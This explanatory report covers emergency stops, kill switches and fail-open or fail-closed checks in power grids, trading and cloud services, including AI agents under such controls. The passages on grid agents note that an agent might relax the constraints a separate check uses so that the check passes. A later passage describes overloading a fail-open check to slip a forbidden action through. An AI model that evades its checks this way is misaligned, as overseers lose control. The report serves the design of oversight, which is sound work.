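The next large trip came nineteen seconds after the one in Granada, and the whole system then collapsed in eight seconds. Spain could have lowered the voltage by connecting more of its shunt reactors, which are large coils that absorb reactive power. According to ENTSO-E, about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected at 12:32. Operators had to switch in the rest by hand, which took too long. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that they had disconnected some of the reactors only minutes earlier, when the swings made the voltage too low.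 Bialek notes that about half the shunt reactors in France can connect automatically when the voltage rises quickly.

The generators, meanwhile, could act much faster than the operators. According to ENTSO-E's slides, plants without limits on how fast they changed output sometimes changed it about as abruptly as switching equipment on or off would. Reactive power followed output, so the voltage changed just as fast.

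Some plants also disconnected when they should have stayed on. The final report found that many protection settings did not follow the rules or did not suit the grid's needs. Some plants tripped immediately, although a short delay might have let a brief voltage peak pass. Enlit, an energy-industry publisher, adds that some protection measured the voltage away from the plant's connection to the grid, so it could react to a local problem. *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (Gouverneur, 2025) reports that the voltage on the grid side of the Granada transformer was 417.9 kilovolts when it tripped, well below Spain's upper limit of 435.

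Correct settings might not have prevented the cascade, because Spain had left little room between normal operation and disconnection. Its grid could run at up to 435 kilovolts, while generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440, depending on their age. In Badajoz, the last reading before the trips was 434.0 kilovolts. It is also unclear how much of the cascade wrong settings caused, because the panel could not establish the cause of most of the trips between 12:33:17 and 12:33:18.

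The grid's emergency protection pushed the rising voltage even higher. Automatic load shedding disconnects customers when the grid's frequency falls, which normally means there is too little generation. It worked as designed, but the customers it disconnected had been absorbing reactive power, which had helped to hold the voltage down. Bialek adds that blocking the load shedding would not have prevented the blackout.

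Other trips did limit the damage. The lines to France disconnected, which kept the disturbance from spreading to the rest of Europe. A trip at the edge of a failing system can contain the failure, while a trip inside it can remove equipment the system needs.

Load shedding can also fail even when it responds to the right problem. ENTSO-E's *4 July 2025 grid incident in the Czech Republic* (2026) describes a blackout that began when a broken wire took out a 400-kilovolt line. Other lines overloaded, and after one of them disconnected, the affected area lost its two remaining connections to the grid. Generation in the area fell so far short of demand that load shedding could not stop the frequency from falling, and the area's grid collapsed immediately.

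Spain had warnings before the blackout: EPRI, a US research institute for the power industry, describes repeated breaches of the voltage limits and frequent disconnections by overvoltage protection. In IEC 61508 terms, the demand rate was already high. The rules had also changed more slowly than the mix of generators. The grid operator had asked to have renewable plants help control the voltage and was waiting for the regulator's approval, according to *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) from the UK Energy Research Centre (UKERC).

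The panel recommends automatic control of shunt reactors, checks on generators' protection settings, an inquiry after every unexpected trip in normal operation, and emergency plans that cover fast changes in voltage. The recommendations are voluntary, but Spain has begun to let renewable plants control voltage, which should help to break the cycle. These plants can absorb more reactive power as voltage rises, so those that stay connected can make up for some of those that trip.

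### AI in plant and grid control

The limited published evidence on AI that directly controls industrial plants suggests that the trip layer has so far stayed separate from the AI. In 2022, Yokogawa, a maker of control systems, and the chemicals company JSR let an AI program run part of a chemical plant for 35 days. The plant's existing safety system remained in place to handle trips. Accounts of later projects mostly describe AI that chooses targets for the ordinary controller or advises staff, again with a separate safety system. Many of these accounts come from vendors, who have little reason to publish failures.

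*A-CPES* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that the few prototype AI agents for power grids control only simulated grids. It proposes an untested framework for using agents on real ones. The framework would keep agents out of protection systems that act within milliseconds or seconds, because engineers need to test those systems exhaustively and an agent's behavior varies from one run to the next. Agents would instead do work that takes minutes to days, such as revising the schedule of which power stations run.

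For some faster tasks, including voltage control, Zhang and colleagues would let the agent act within limits and call a person when it exceeds them. But in the Iberian blackout, only 22 seconds passed between the Granada trip and the moment the peninsula began to fall out of step with Europe, so a person might not have been able to respond in time. An automatic device, such as a self-connecting shunt reactor, would still have to back up the agent. Zhang and colleagues also want regular drills in which operators withdraw the agent and measure whether staff can take over in the time available.

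Separate equipment does not guarantee that a check is independent if an AI agent can change the limits the check uses. Sometimes no grid plan satisfies every constraint, and the agent might relax one to get an answer. Zhang and colleagues point out that a check using the relaxed constraint would find nothing wrong. They propose specifying in advance which constraints the agent may relax and having a separate system veto any other change.

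They also warn that a plan can pass through unsafe states before reaching a safe one. An agent that switches several lines in the wrong order may briefly overload one of them, even if the final arrangement is safe. Protection on the real grid responds to that brief overload, so the plan could still cause a trip even if its final state passed a check.

An AI can make a safety system less effective without touching it, by creating more demands on it. Optimisers often save money by running a plant closer to its limits, where a small disturbance is more likely to cause a trip. If the plant in the earlier example went from one demand in ten years to one a year, its hazard rate would rise more than sevenfold, from 0.00097 to 0.0074. The trip would still pass its yearly test, so the operator would have to count demands before and after installing the optimiser to notice the change.

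## Limits, halts and kill switches in high-speed trading

A process plant may need an emergency shutdown once in ten years, but a trading firm has to check every order, and it may send thousands a second. Once a faulty order is matched with a buyer or seller, the trade is binding, so a late stop leaves the firm with a position it didn't intend to take. Firms and exchanges therefore put several controls between a trading program and the market. The fastest of these act in less than a thousandth of a second, and the slowest can close the market for the day.

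### The path of an order

When a trading program places an order, the order first goes to the firm's gateway, the equipment that connects the firm to the exchange. The gateway compares the order's price, size and value with preset maximums, called pre-trade limits, and rejects the order if it exceeds any of them. This usually takes well under a millisecond, and the order waits until the check finishes. A faulty order that exceeds a limit therefore never reaches the exchange and creates no exposure, however fast the program runs.

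A check on individual orders will pass a thousand small orders that together could ruin the firm, so firms also limit totals. One such limit is an execution throttle, which disables a strategy after a set number of trades, so it trips sooner when the strategy trades faster.

An order within all these limits goes to the exchange. Software monitors the firm's orders and trades and alerts staff if something looks wrong. The staff then have to work out what is happening, which can take minutes. If they use the kill switch, the cancellations usually reach the exchange within milliseconds.

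Exchanges have their own stops, which are triggered by prices. In the US, each stock has a band around its average price over the previous five minutes, and no trade may occur outside it. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that stock pauses for five minutes. Trading in all US shares halts for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, for another 15 minutes if it falls 13%, and for the rest of the day if it falls 20%.

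| Stop | What sets it off | Time scale | What it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade limit | An order above a maximum | Usually under a millisecond | That order |
| Execution throttle | A set number of repeated trades | Shorter at higher trading rates | The strategy |
| Real-time alert | Unusual trading | Seconds, plus the time staff need | Nothing until somebody acts |
| Kill switch | A command | Milliseconds after the command | Unexecuted orders |
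| Price band | A price far from its recent average | 15 seconds, then a five-minute pause | One stock |
| Market halt | A large fall in the index | 15 minutes or the rest of the day | All US shares |

An exchange's price pauses and market halts protect the market more than they protect a trading firm. They begin only after prices have moved, and a firm can lose a great deal on trades that barely move prices.

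### European and American rules

The main EU rules on these controls are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), known as RTS 6. Article 15 requires an execution throttle and pre-trade limits on price, value, volume and the number of messages. Once the throttle has disabled a system, the system stays off until a designated staff member turns it back on. A firm may release a blocked order only for a specific trade in exceptional circumstances, after its risk managers have verified the order and a designated person has authorised it.

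Article 16 requires both the trader in charge and an independent risk team to monitor trading in real time. Alerts must appear within five seconds of the event, and the firm must then act "as soon as possible". At 1,500 trades a second, about the average rate in the Knight Capital case below, a firm could make 7,500 trades before the alert appeared.

Article 17 also requires controls after trades are made. The firm has to track its exposure to losses continuously and compare its records with those of exchanges and brokers, in real time if they supply the data in real time. The comparison can reveal trades that the firm's software failed to record.

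Article 12 requires a firm to have a kill switch that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on any or all of the exchanges and other venues it uses. The firm must also know which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order. Otherwise, it could not cancel one faulty program's orders without cancelling everyone else's.

The American counterpart is Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) Rule 15c3-5 (*17 CFR § 240.15c3–5*, 2011). Brokers with direct access to a market must have controls that reject any order that would put the broker or a customer over a preset credit or capital limit. The controls must also reject orders with an unreasonable price or size and apparent duplicates. The broker must review the controls every year, and its chief executive must certify them.

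Rule 15c3-5 does not mention a kill switch. Automatic rejection makes this omission less important, because it blocks new orders without waiting for a person. Cancelling existing orders does not block the ones a faulty program sends next.

### What a kill switch leaves behind

Because a kill switch does not undo completed trades, Article 14 requires firms to have separate arrangements for shutting down an algorithm and for managing the positions it leaves behind. The shutdown must not cause disorderly trading, so cutting the connection may not be enough.

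Cancelling orders can even increase a firm's risk. Suppose a firm buys $10 million of shares and plans to sell $10 million of futures, contracts whose value follows the same shares. If the shares fall, the gain on the futures offsets the loss. But if somebody uses the kill switch after the firm has bought the shares and before it has sold the futures, the firm has no such protection, and a 3% fall in the share price would cost it $300,000.

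A trading firm is in a safe state when it holds positions it can afford to keep. A kill switch stops trading but doesn't necessarily leave the firm in that state, so somebody may have to trade again to reach it. Selling a large position quickly pushes the price down, while selling slowly leaves the firm exposed to market moves in the meantime.

Exchanges sometimes cancel trades at plainly wrong prices. According to CME Group, which runs futures exchanges, Nasdaq announced after the crash of 6 May 2010 that it would cancel all trades more than 60% away from the market price, so a trade at half the market price would have stood. But uncertainty over which trades will be cancelled can make traders less willing to deal, according to a finding by US regulators quoted by Benzinga, a financial news site. In a crash, that could drive away the buyers the market needs.

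### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a US broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. In July 2012, it installed new code on its order router, a program that splits large orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician did not install the code on one of the router's eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

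The eighth server still had an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new software reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. Power Peg originally counted the shares traded and stopped when an order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counter elsewhere without retesting the function, so Power Peg would keep sending orders if it was switched on again.

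On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital's trading system mishandled 212 customer orders and made 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes, or nearly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not have. It lost more than $460 million on these positions, which a kill switch could not have removed.

Knight could have caught the fault before trading began at 9:30 a.m. Starting at about 8:01, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that referred to the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

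After the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit was not connected to any control that could block orders. At the average rate that morning, the unwanted positions would have passed $2 million in less than a second. The monitoring program did not display the limit or raise alerts, so somebody had to watch it. It also ran late when trading was heavy, which made its figures less accurate.

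Knight had no procedure for halting the router when it misbehaved. Its technology team tried to find and repair the fault while the system was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked correctly, which caused more customer orders to activate Power Peg on those servers as well.

Knight's team needed the right diagnosis to repair the router, but they could have disconnected it as soon as they knew it was sending orders it should not send. Disconnecting it would have interrupted customers' trading, but even an expensive false alarm would have cost less than a few minutes of investigation, because Knight's eventual loss averaged about $10 million for each minute the fault lasted. The SEC concluded that technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system.

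An automatic stop would have been better still, and Knight already had one for some strategies in one of its trading groups. Knight had also been warned the previous October, when a desk mistakenly traded on test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that system but didn't consider whether others could send faulty orders. Knight paid $12 million to settle the SEC's charges, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under Rule 15c3-5.

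### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

Citigroup had many of the controls that Knight lacked, and they stopped most of a much larger error. The *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority describes a London trader who wanted to sell $58 million of European shares. The trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of index units instead of the field for their value in dollars. This created a $444 billion basket of orders in 349 stocks.

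The trader checked a field that normally showed the basket's value. But the price feed was unavailable, so the software used a price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000. Apart from the minus sign, this was the figure the trader expected. Other fields on the screen showed the correct value.

The order system had hard blocks, which a trader could not override, and soft blocks, which were warnings a trader could dismiss. The hard blocks stopped 58 orders worth a total of $248 billion because each order exceeded $2 billion or 200 million shares. A single pop-up listed the warnings for both kinds of block in 711 lines, of which only 18 were visible without scrolling. The trader dismissed all the soft blocks at once without reading to the end, then clicked "OK" on a final confirmation that showed a remaining value of about $196 billion.

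One of the dismissed warnings should have given the value of the whole basket. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises large UK financial firms, reports that the warning instead showed that the value was unavailable for lack of market data. It was also at the bottom of the list. This check was fail-open, because the order could still go ahead without the data. The next system was stricter and rejected seven orders because of missing data or closed markets.

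| What happened to the basket | Value |
|---|---|
| Entered by mistake | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks | $248 billion |
| Rejected by the next system | $7 billion |
| Suspended automatically after trading began | $163 billion |
| Sold before the trader cancelled | $1.4 billion |

Most of what remained after the suspensions was still unsold when the trader cancelled the sale. The selling program limited the damage by spreading the sale over the whole day, which gave people more time to stop it, just as placing a light curtain further from a press does. If the program had tried to sell everything at once, the trader could hardly have intervened in time.

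The program began selling at 08:56:40. Within six seconds, the system raised 284 alerts about unusually large orders. The team that usually watched for such alerts was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not pass them on. That desk was busy answering clients' questions about the falling market and searching the news for the cause. A separate team's software filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders, according to the PRA. That team sent an email about the problem 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order.

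At 09:07, the trader looked at a risk screen for another reason and noticed a large, fast-growing position that should not have been there. Finding the error had taken about ten minutes. Cancelling the order took several attempts, the last of which succeeded at 09:10:30. At the average rate of selling, about $350 million of the $1.4 billion was sold during the roughly three and a half minutes it took to cancel. Citigroup lost $48 million. An index of European shares fell to just over 4% below its previous close within five minutes of the first sale.

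A hard block on the value of the whole basket would have prevented all of this. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, but its London desk had not. The $2 billion limit on a single order was more than 30 times the value of the entire sale the trader had intended. Another control suspended trading in a stock after its price moved 15%, a threshold Citigroup had raised from 5% during the market turmoil of March 2020 and had not reviewed since.

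The PRA also found that Citigroup had tested its systems one at a time, without following orders through all of them. Within two weeks, the firm added a $4 billion hard block on baskets, cut the single-order limit to $250 million and returned the price threshold to 5%. The two regulators fined it nearly £62 million in total.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The errors at Knight and Citigroup each began inside one firm. On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour, although no single program had malfunctioned in the same way. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a joint staff report by the SEC and the CFTC, which regulates US futures markets.

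At 2:32 p.m., a fund manager's program started to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500. It set its pace at 9% of the trading volume in the previous minute, without regard to price or time, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*. High-speed traders first bought many of the contracts, then began to sell them. They also passed contracts back and forth among themselves, which raised the volume. The extra volume made the program sell faster, even though there were few new buyers.

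By 2:45, the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, worth around $1.9 billion. According to Duffy's (2010) testimony to the US Senate on behalf of CME Group, the final fall was 12.75 index points in about half a second. That triggered Stop Logic, an automatic pause on CME's exchange meant to prevent a chain reaction among stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once the price drops to a chosen level. Each sale can lower the price enough to trigger the next.

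Trading in the E-mini stopped at 2:45:28 and resumed five seconds later. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders but could not trade (Institute for Financial Markets, 2011). According to the staff report passage reprinted by Mother Jones (2010), selling pressure eased during the pause, more buyers appeared, and prices then stabilised. The fund manager's program kept selling into the rising market until 2:51, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

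The pause therefore worked without stopping the program that had done so much of the selling. It gave other traders time to see that prices were low and to enter orders. A person could not have ordered the pause in time, because the fall that triggered it took only half a second.

CME Group's pause in E-mini trading did not cover individual shares. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in shares that were falling fast, but only on its own market. Orders moved to other exchanges, where there were sometimes almost no buyers. More than two minutes after the E-mini resumed trading, shares in the consulting firm Accenture traded at one cent, according to CME. The SEC's chairman, according to Euromoney's *FX comment*, said that differences between exchanges' rules had made the disruption worse. CME has an interest in contrasting its pause with New York's slowdown, but its criticism here agrees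 with the SEC chairman's.

Benzinga also reports from the staff findings that no market halt took effect that day. The Dow Jones fell about 9%, short of the lowest threshold at the time, which was 10%. The SEC was already working with exchanges that month on pauses for individual stocks, which later developed into today's price bands.

### Do market halts help?

The recovery after the five-second pause is probably the best-known evidence for halts. CME Group (2010) credited the pause with the rally and urged regulators to require similar pauses elsewhere. The timing supports CME's explanation, since the E-mini reached its low just as the pause began. But it was a single event, and buyers might have returned a few seconds later anyway. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, an advisory committee to the two regulators also thought the pause had worked, but warned that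 five seconds might be too short after major news. Traders can notice a strange price in five seconds, but they may need much longer to work out how a bank failure should affect prices.

Critics of halts worry about the "magnet effect", in which an approaching halt causes some of the selling it was supposed to calm. If trading stops when the index has fallen 7%, and it has already fallen 6%, people who need to sell that day may rush to do so before the halt, and their sales may push the loss to 7%.

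China's experience in January 2016 looks like an example. Its new rule paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. On 4 and 7 January, the market fell 5%, reopened after the pause and was soon down 7%. On 7 January, it was open for less than half an hour in total. The authorities then suspended the rule after only four trading days.

In March 2020, by contrast, US shares fell 7% on four days and trading paused each time, but the index never reached the next threshold, at 13%. The gap between thresholds may explain part of the difference. Chinese traders still waiting to sell after the first halt knew that another 2% fall would lock them in until the next day, whereas the US thresholds were six percentage points apart. Still, the US market closed below the 7% level on three of the four days, so the pauses did not end the selling.

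The magnet effect is hard to measure because halts happen only when prices are already falling fast. A rapid fall towards the threshold may come from fear of the halt or from the bad news that started the fall, and nobody can observe how the same day would have gone without the rule.

Halts in individual stocks can also interfere with one another. On the morning of 24 August 2015, the US price bands triggered nearly 1,300 pauses in more than 470 stocks and exchange-traded funds. When shares in an exchange-traded fund become cheaper than the fund's holdings, traders can usually profit by buying the fund's shares and selling the holdings, which brings the prices back together. That morning, many traders could not buy the fund, could not sell its holdings, or could not tell what the holdings were worth. Some funds fell far below the value of their holdings, which led to more pauses.

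Each pause followed its rule, much as many generators in the Iberian blackout disconnected according to their settings. In both cases, stops triggered only by local conditions removed something the wider system needed. Exchanges later changed how paused securities reopen, partly to avoid pausing the same security repeatedly. A halt across all linked markets prevents trades from moving elsewhere, as they did in 2010, and keeps prices from getting out of step, as they did in 2015. But it also stops far more healthy trading, so exchanges reserve it for very large falls.

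### AI trading agents

In the speech *Agents of change*, Bank of England deputy governor Breeden (2026) considers what would happen if AI agents took over more trading decisions. She says that trading firms so far mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly. She is concerned that many agents may respond to the same event in the same way and worsen a fall in prices. This could happen even if each agent stayed within its firm's limits.

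Breeden raises the possibility of guardrails, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, that would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown, but she does not propose a rule. The Bank is experimenting with simulated markets, together with Germany's central bank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements, to learn which features of an agent's design might lead to herding. Breeden says such work could also test whether markets are resilient enough and whether public policy goals could be built into agents' objectives.

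A kill switch aimed only at AI agents would require a way to identify their orders. Under the European Commission's Article 12, a firm must be able to trace each order to an algorithm and a trader, desk or client, but the firm does not have to record which AI model the algorithm uses. If agents at ten firms relied on the same faulty model, each firm could cancel only its own orders and might not realise that the others had the same problem.

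Stopping only the AI agents could also deepen a crash by removing buyers, if agents came to do much of the buying. The five-second pause in 2010 helped because buyers were able to return, and many of today's buyers are programs. A short pause for everyone would avoid this problem, but it might be too short for agents that take longer to reason than older programs do. An agent that needs 30 seconds to reach a decision would still be using prices from before the pause when trading resumed five seconds later.

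Breeden also says that relying on a human in the loop for every action by an agent is probably unrealistic. She suggests that finance may need more sophisticated rules on governance and accountability. The Bank and the FCA are exploring the issue through their AI Consortium, a group of experts from finance, technology firms and universities. On 10 June 2026, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, opened a consultation on sound practices for adopting AI.

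The Knight and Citigroup cases show why a firm can remove the human from each decision without giving up control. Knight's staff were watching as the losses grew, and Citigroup's trader personally approved a $196 billion sale. In both cases, a firm-wide or basket-wide limit set in advance would have controlled the orders better than the person did. Such a limit would work equally well on an AI agent's orders, as long as the agent could not change it. It would not stop a hundred agents at different firms from all selling within their limits, so Breeden's market-wide guardrails would have to cover that case.

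## When checks and stops in software cannot keep up

A trading gateway compares each order with a few preset numbers, so it nearly always finishes in time. Many other software checks are slower because they look up permissions in a database, count how much of a service a customer has used, or use a second AI model to assess whether an action is safe. Such a check can fall behind when traffic rises, and the service then has to act or refuse without the result.

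### How a timeout sets the default

Suppose a program tries to delete a customer's file. An enforcement point, the code that can carry out or block the deletion, holds the request until a policy engine returns "allow" or "refuse".

The enforcement point can't wait forever, because each waiting request takes up memory and a network connection, and enough of them would freeze the whole service. Programmers therefore set a timeout, the longest the enforcement point will wait. When the time runs out, a separate piece of code determines what happens to the request, and therefore whether the system is fail-closed or fail-open in practice, regardless of its documented design.

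A service may block the action when the engine refuses, block it when the engine has crashed, and still let it through when the engine is late. Testing the service by switching the engine off would not reveal this fault. The engine's log can also be misleading. If the timeout is 100 milliseconds and the engine answers "refuse" after 120, the log shows a refusal even though the service deleted the file 20 milliseconds earlier.

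An engine can also answer in time but be unsure of its answer. *The Alignment Flywheel* (Malomgré and Simoens, 2026) describes a design in which a "safety oracle" scores each action that an AI system proposes and reports how uncertain the score is. A separate enforcement layer blocks actions with unsafe scores and allows those with safe ones. If the oracle is too uncertain, or if people have audited too few similar cases, the layer fails closed or halts and sends the case for review. Because enforcement is separate from the oracle, the operator, not the oracle's supplier, chooses what happens when the oracle can't give a reliable score.

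### What happens as the queue fills

A check can be late even when it has spare capacity, because requests arrive in bunches and some take longer than others. Suppose that a single check handles an average of μ requests a second and receives λ, with random arrivals and random service times. In the standard model of such a queue, the chance that a request takes longer than t seconds, including its wait, is

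P(late) = e^(−(μ − λ)t)

The table uses a check that handles 100 requests a second and a timeout of 100 milliseconds.

| Requests a second | Average time to an answer | Late answers | Late answers a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 ms | 0.7% | 0.3 |
| 70 | 33 ms | 5% | 3.5 |
| 80 | 50 ms | 14% | 11 |
| 90 | 100 ms | 37% | 33 |
| 95 | 200 ms | 61% | 58 |

At 50 requests a second, the timeout is five times the average response time, and few answers come too late. At 90, 37% do. If the service is fail-open, 33 actions a second then go ahead unchecked, about a hundred times as many as at the lower rate, although traffic has less than doubled. If it is fail-closed, it refuses those requests. A daily average can hide this, because a service that averages 50 requests a second may receive 90 in its busiest hour.

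At 90 requests a second, raising the timeout to 500 milliseconds would bring late answers back down to 0.7%, but users would have to wait longer. At 100 requests a second or more, the queue keeps growing, so no timeout is long enough.

Adding capacity works better, but the benefit depends on how requests are queued. Ten copies of the check with separate queues, each receiving 90 requests a second, would still be late 37% of the time. If the ten copies shared one queue, only about 0.04% of requests would be late, because no request would wait behind a slow one while another copy was idle.

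### Retries and load shedding

Programs often send a request again when they get no answer. This works well if the network lost the first request, but it adds work if the check is already overloaded. At 80 requests a second, 14% of answers are late. Retrying each of those requests once adds 11 requests a second, which brings the load to 91 and the share of late answers to about 40%. Retrying that 40% brings the load to 112, which is more than the check can handle.

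The overload can then outlast the surge that caused it. If traffic falls back to 50 requests a second but programs retry each failed request three times, the check may still receive 200 a second. It may also spend much of its time on requests whose senders have given up. Programs can avoid this by using randomised exponential backoff, which means waiting longer after each failure and adding a random delay so that they don't all retry at once.

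The check can also use load shedding, which means turning some requests away immediately so that the rest get an answer in time. At 110 requests a second, the queue would grow until every answer was late. If the check turns away 40 of those each second, 95% of the remaining 70 get a timely answer. But the enforcement point has to treat a request that is turned away as refused, or the action will go ahead unchecked.

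A service can check some actions before they happen and leave others for later review. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (Koch, 2026) suggests checking an action beforehand when the harm would be hard to undo, the facts are available and the rule is clear. In Koch's example, an AI agent buys supplies for a company. Software can confirm that a supplier is on the approved list before the agent places an order, while auditors can review later whether the agent ranks suppliers fairly. When the system is busy, it can postpone the reviews and keep its capacity for the supplier check.

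Koch's method is a proposal that still needs testing on real agents, and Malomgré and Simoens have demonstrated their design only in two limited scenarios. Sending uncertain cases for review also creates another queue, which a faster AI system fills sooner. Malomgré and Simoens acknowledge that review capacity may be limited.

Somebody may also overload a check on purpose, which could get a forbidden action past a fail-open check or shut down a service that relies on a fail-closed one. An operator can limit each customer's share of the queue and reserve capacity for checking the most dangerous actions. An alert on the number of timeouts also helps, because a fail-open service that is skipping its checks otherwise looks healthy to its users.

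### Google Cloud, 12 June 2025

Google's policy check failed because of bad data rather than heavy traffic, but overload then delayed the recovery. *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), published by the software firm Ventrata, a Google customer, reprints Google's account of the outage. Google checks each request to its cloud services against authorisation rules, policies and quotas (limits on how much a customer may use). A program called Service Control does part of this checking in every region.

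On 29 May 2025, Google added a new quota check to Service Control. It released the code region by region, but this cautious rollout never tested the check, which would run only after a particular kind of policy change. The code could not handle missing data, though engineers could turn it off with a "red button".

At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on 12 June, someone entered a policy with blank fields. Google's database copied it around the world within seconds, and Service Control began to crash repeatedly in every region. Engineers were working on the problem within two minutes and found the cause within ten. But the red button was not ready to roll out until about 25 minutes after the incident started, and the rollout finished within 40 minutes of the start.

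Most of that delay came after the engineers knew what was wrong. The faulty policy reached every region in seconds, but the switch that disabled the faulty code took 15 minutes to roll out. An emergency switch on such a system needs to roll out about as fast as a fault can spread.

The button was also not enough to end the outage in the largest regions, where many copies of Service Control restarted together and overloaded the database they all read from. The copies had no randomised backoff, so engineers had to limit how fast they restarted and send some traffic to other databases. One region took up to about 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover fully. The outage also took down the system for posting public notices, so Google's first notice appeared about an hour after the crashes began.

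Google promised to divide Service Control into isolated parts that fail open, so requests can continue when a check breaks. This seems sensible for a quota check, because a customer who exceeds a limit for an hour usually does little damage, but it would be dangerous for a check that decides who may read a company's files. Google did not list the checks that would fail open, but isolating them would let it choose a different default for each.

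### Cloudflare, 18 November 2025

Cloudflare runs a network between websites and their visitors that speeds up traffic and filters out attacks. Its Bot Management filter uses an AI model to estimate whether a visitor is a person or a program. The model needs a file of features, which are the traits it uses to make this estimate. Cloudflare regenerates the file every five minutes to keep up with new kinds of bots.

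Prince (2025), the company's chief executive, explains in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* that a change to database permissions filled this file with duplicates. The software reserved memory for 200 features, well above the 60 or so normally in use, and crashed when the file exceeded that limit. Cloudflare's newer traffic software then returned errors instead of web pages.

According to Prince's timeline, the first errors on customers' traffic appeared at 11:28 UTC, and an automated test detected them at 11:31. Engineers stopped the distribution of bad files at 14:24 and had a good file in place across the network by 14:30, but the last services did not recover until 17:06. Detection therefore took 3 minutes, reaching a decision took 2 hours and 53 minutes, carrying out the command took 6 minutes, and full recovery took another 2 hours and 36 minutes.

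The decision took so long partly because the fault kept disappearing. Only some of the database servers had the new permissions at first, so each new file could be good or bad, and the network recovered and failed again. Engineers suspected an attack, which seemed more likely when Cloudflare's public status page, which ran on another company's equipment, also went down by coincidence.

Cloudflare's own safeguards also hindered the recovery. According to Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), its plan for preventing a repeat, security controls kept staff from reaching tools they needed for the repair. Many customers could not log in to change their settings because the login page relied on a Cloudflare bot check that had also failed. After the main repair, a backlog of login attempts and retries overloaded the control panel for another 50 minutes.

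On 5 December, a kill switch triggered a second outage. Cloudflare (2025) had built the switch to disable malfunctioning filter rules quickly and had used it successfully in earlier incidents. Engineers then used it to turn off an internal testing tool. They had never applied it to that type of rule, and the change exposed an old programming error. The command reached the whole network within about a minute, and the error affected customers who accounted for 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic. Automated alerts led staff to declare an incident after three minutes. Staff reversed the change after 24 minutes, and traffic recovered a minute later.

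*Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (Surfing Complexity engineering blog, 2025) still strongly supports kill switches, because every system eventually behaves in ways its designers didn't expect. The outage is a reason to test a kill switch on every type of component it may have to stop. It is a weak argument against having one, since the same fast route that spread the mistake also let Cloudflare reverse it in a minute.

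### What Cloudflare changed

Cloudflare's 2026 *Code Orange* follow-up reports that most internal configuration changes now reach a small part of the network first. Software monitors the results and reverses a change that causes trouble. Staff also have backup ways to log in to 18 important services, and more than 200 people practised using them in April 2026.

If a new configuration file is unreadable, a service should now "fail stale" by continuing to use the last good file. If it has no such file, it fails open when reduced protection would be better than no service, and closed otherwise. Bot Management now fails open without a good file.

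Failing stale works for a list of bot features because a list that is a few hours old is probably still nearly as good. A list of people allowed into a building needs a maximum age, after which the service stops relying on it, because an old copy may still include someone the company dismissed that morning.

Gradual rollouts have a drawback too, because if every change has to go through a slow rollout, so does an emergency stop. Cloudflare used to change its whole network in seconds so that it could respond to new attacks, and its kill switch relied on the same system. A company can keep a fast route for a few stop commands, but it then has to test those commands especially well.

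The repairs caused another outage on 20 February 2026. As part of its *Code Orange* work, Cloudflare (2026) had been replacing a risky manual process for removing customers' internet addresses with an automatic one, and the new automatic task broke.

### Should a broken check let traffic through?

During the November outage, different Cloudflare services failed in different ways, which makes it a useful comparison.

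| Service | What it did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Newer traffic software | Returned errors | Visitors could not reach websites |
| Older traffic software | Gave every visitor a bot score of zero | Sites stayed up, but those that blocked bots also blocked many people |
| Access, which controls logins to companies' internal applications | Refused most new logins | Staff could not log in, but nobody got in without a check |
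| Email Security | Continued without one source of data | It caught less spam, with no critical harm to customers that Cloudflare could see |

Cloudflare argues for failing open because its customers mainly need their websites to work. If the bot filter breaks, letting everyone in may admit some unwanted bots, but blocking everyone does more harm than the bots would. Larger providers also cause more damage when they fail closed, because one fault can block access to thousands of unrelated sites. Cloudflare (2025) called its old approach "incorrectly applied hard-fail logic".

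The argument against failing open is that a filter is most valuable during an attack, and an attack may be what overloads or breaks it. This is one reason the US Defense Department's firewall rules require blocking by default. Cloudflare pointed out that nobody whose login failed had reached the applications behind Access, so it treated failing closed as a success in that service.

Companies may also choose to fail open too often because, as Saltzer and Schroeder argued, wrong refusals are easier to notice than wrong permissions. Google and Cloudflare both moved towards failing open after outages caused by failing closed. Those outages show the harm from blocking too much, but not how much harm the same traffic would have done if it had been let through unchecked.

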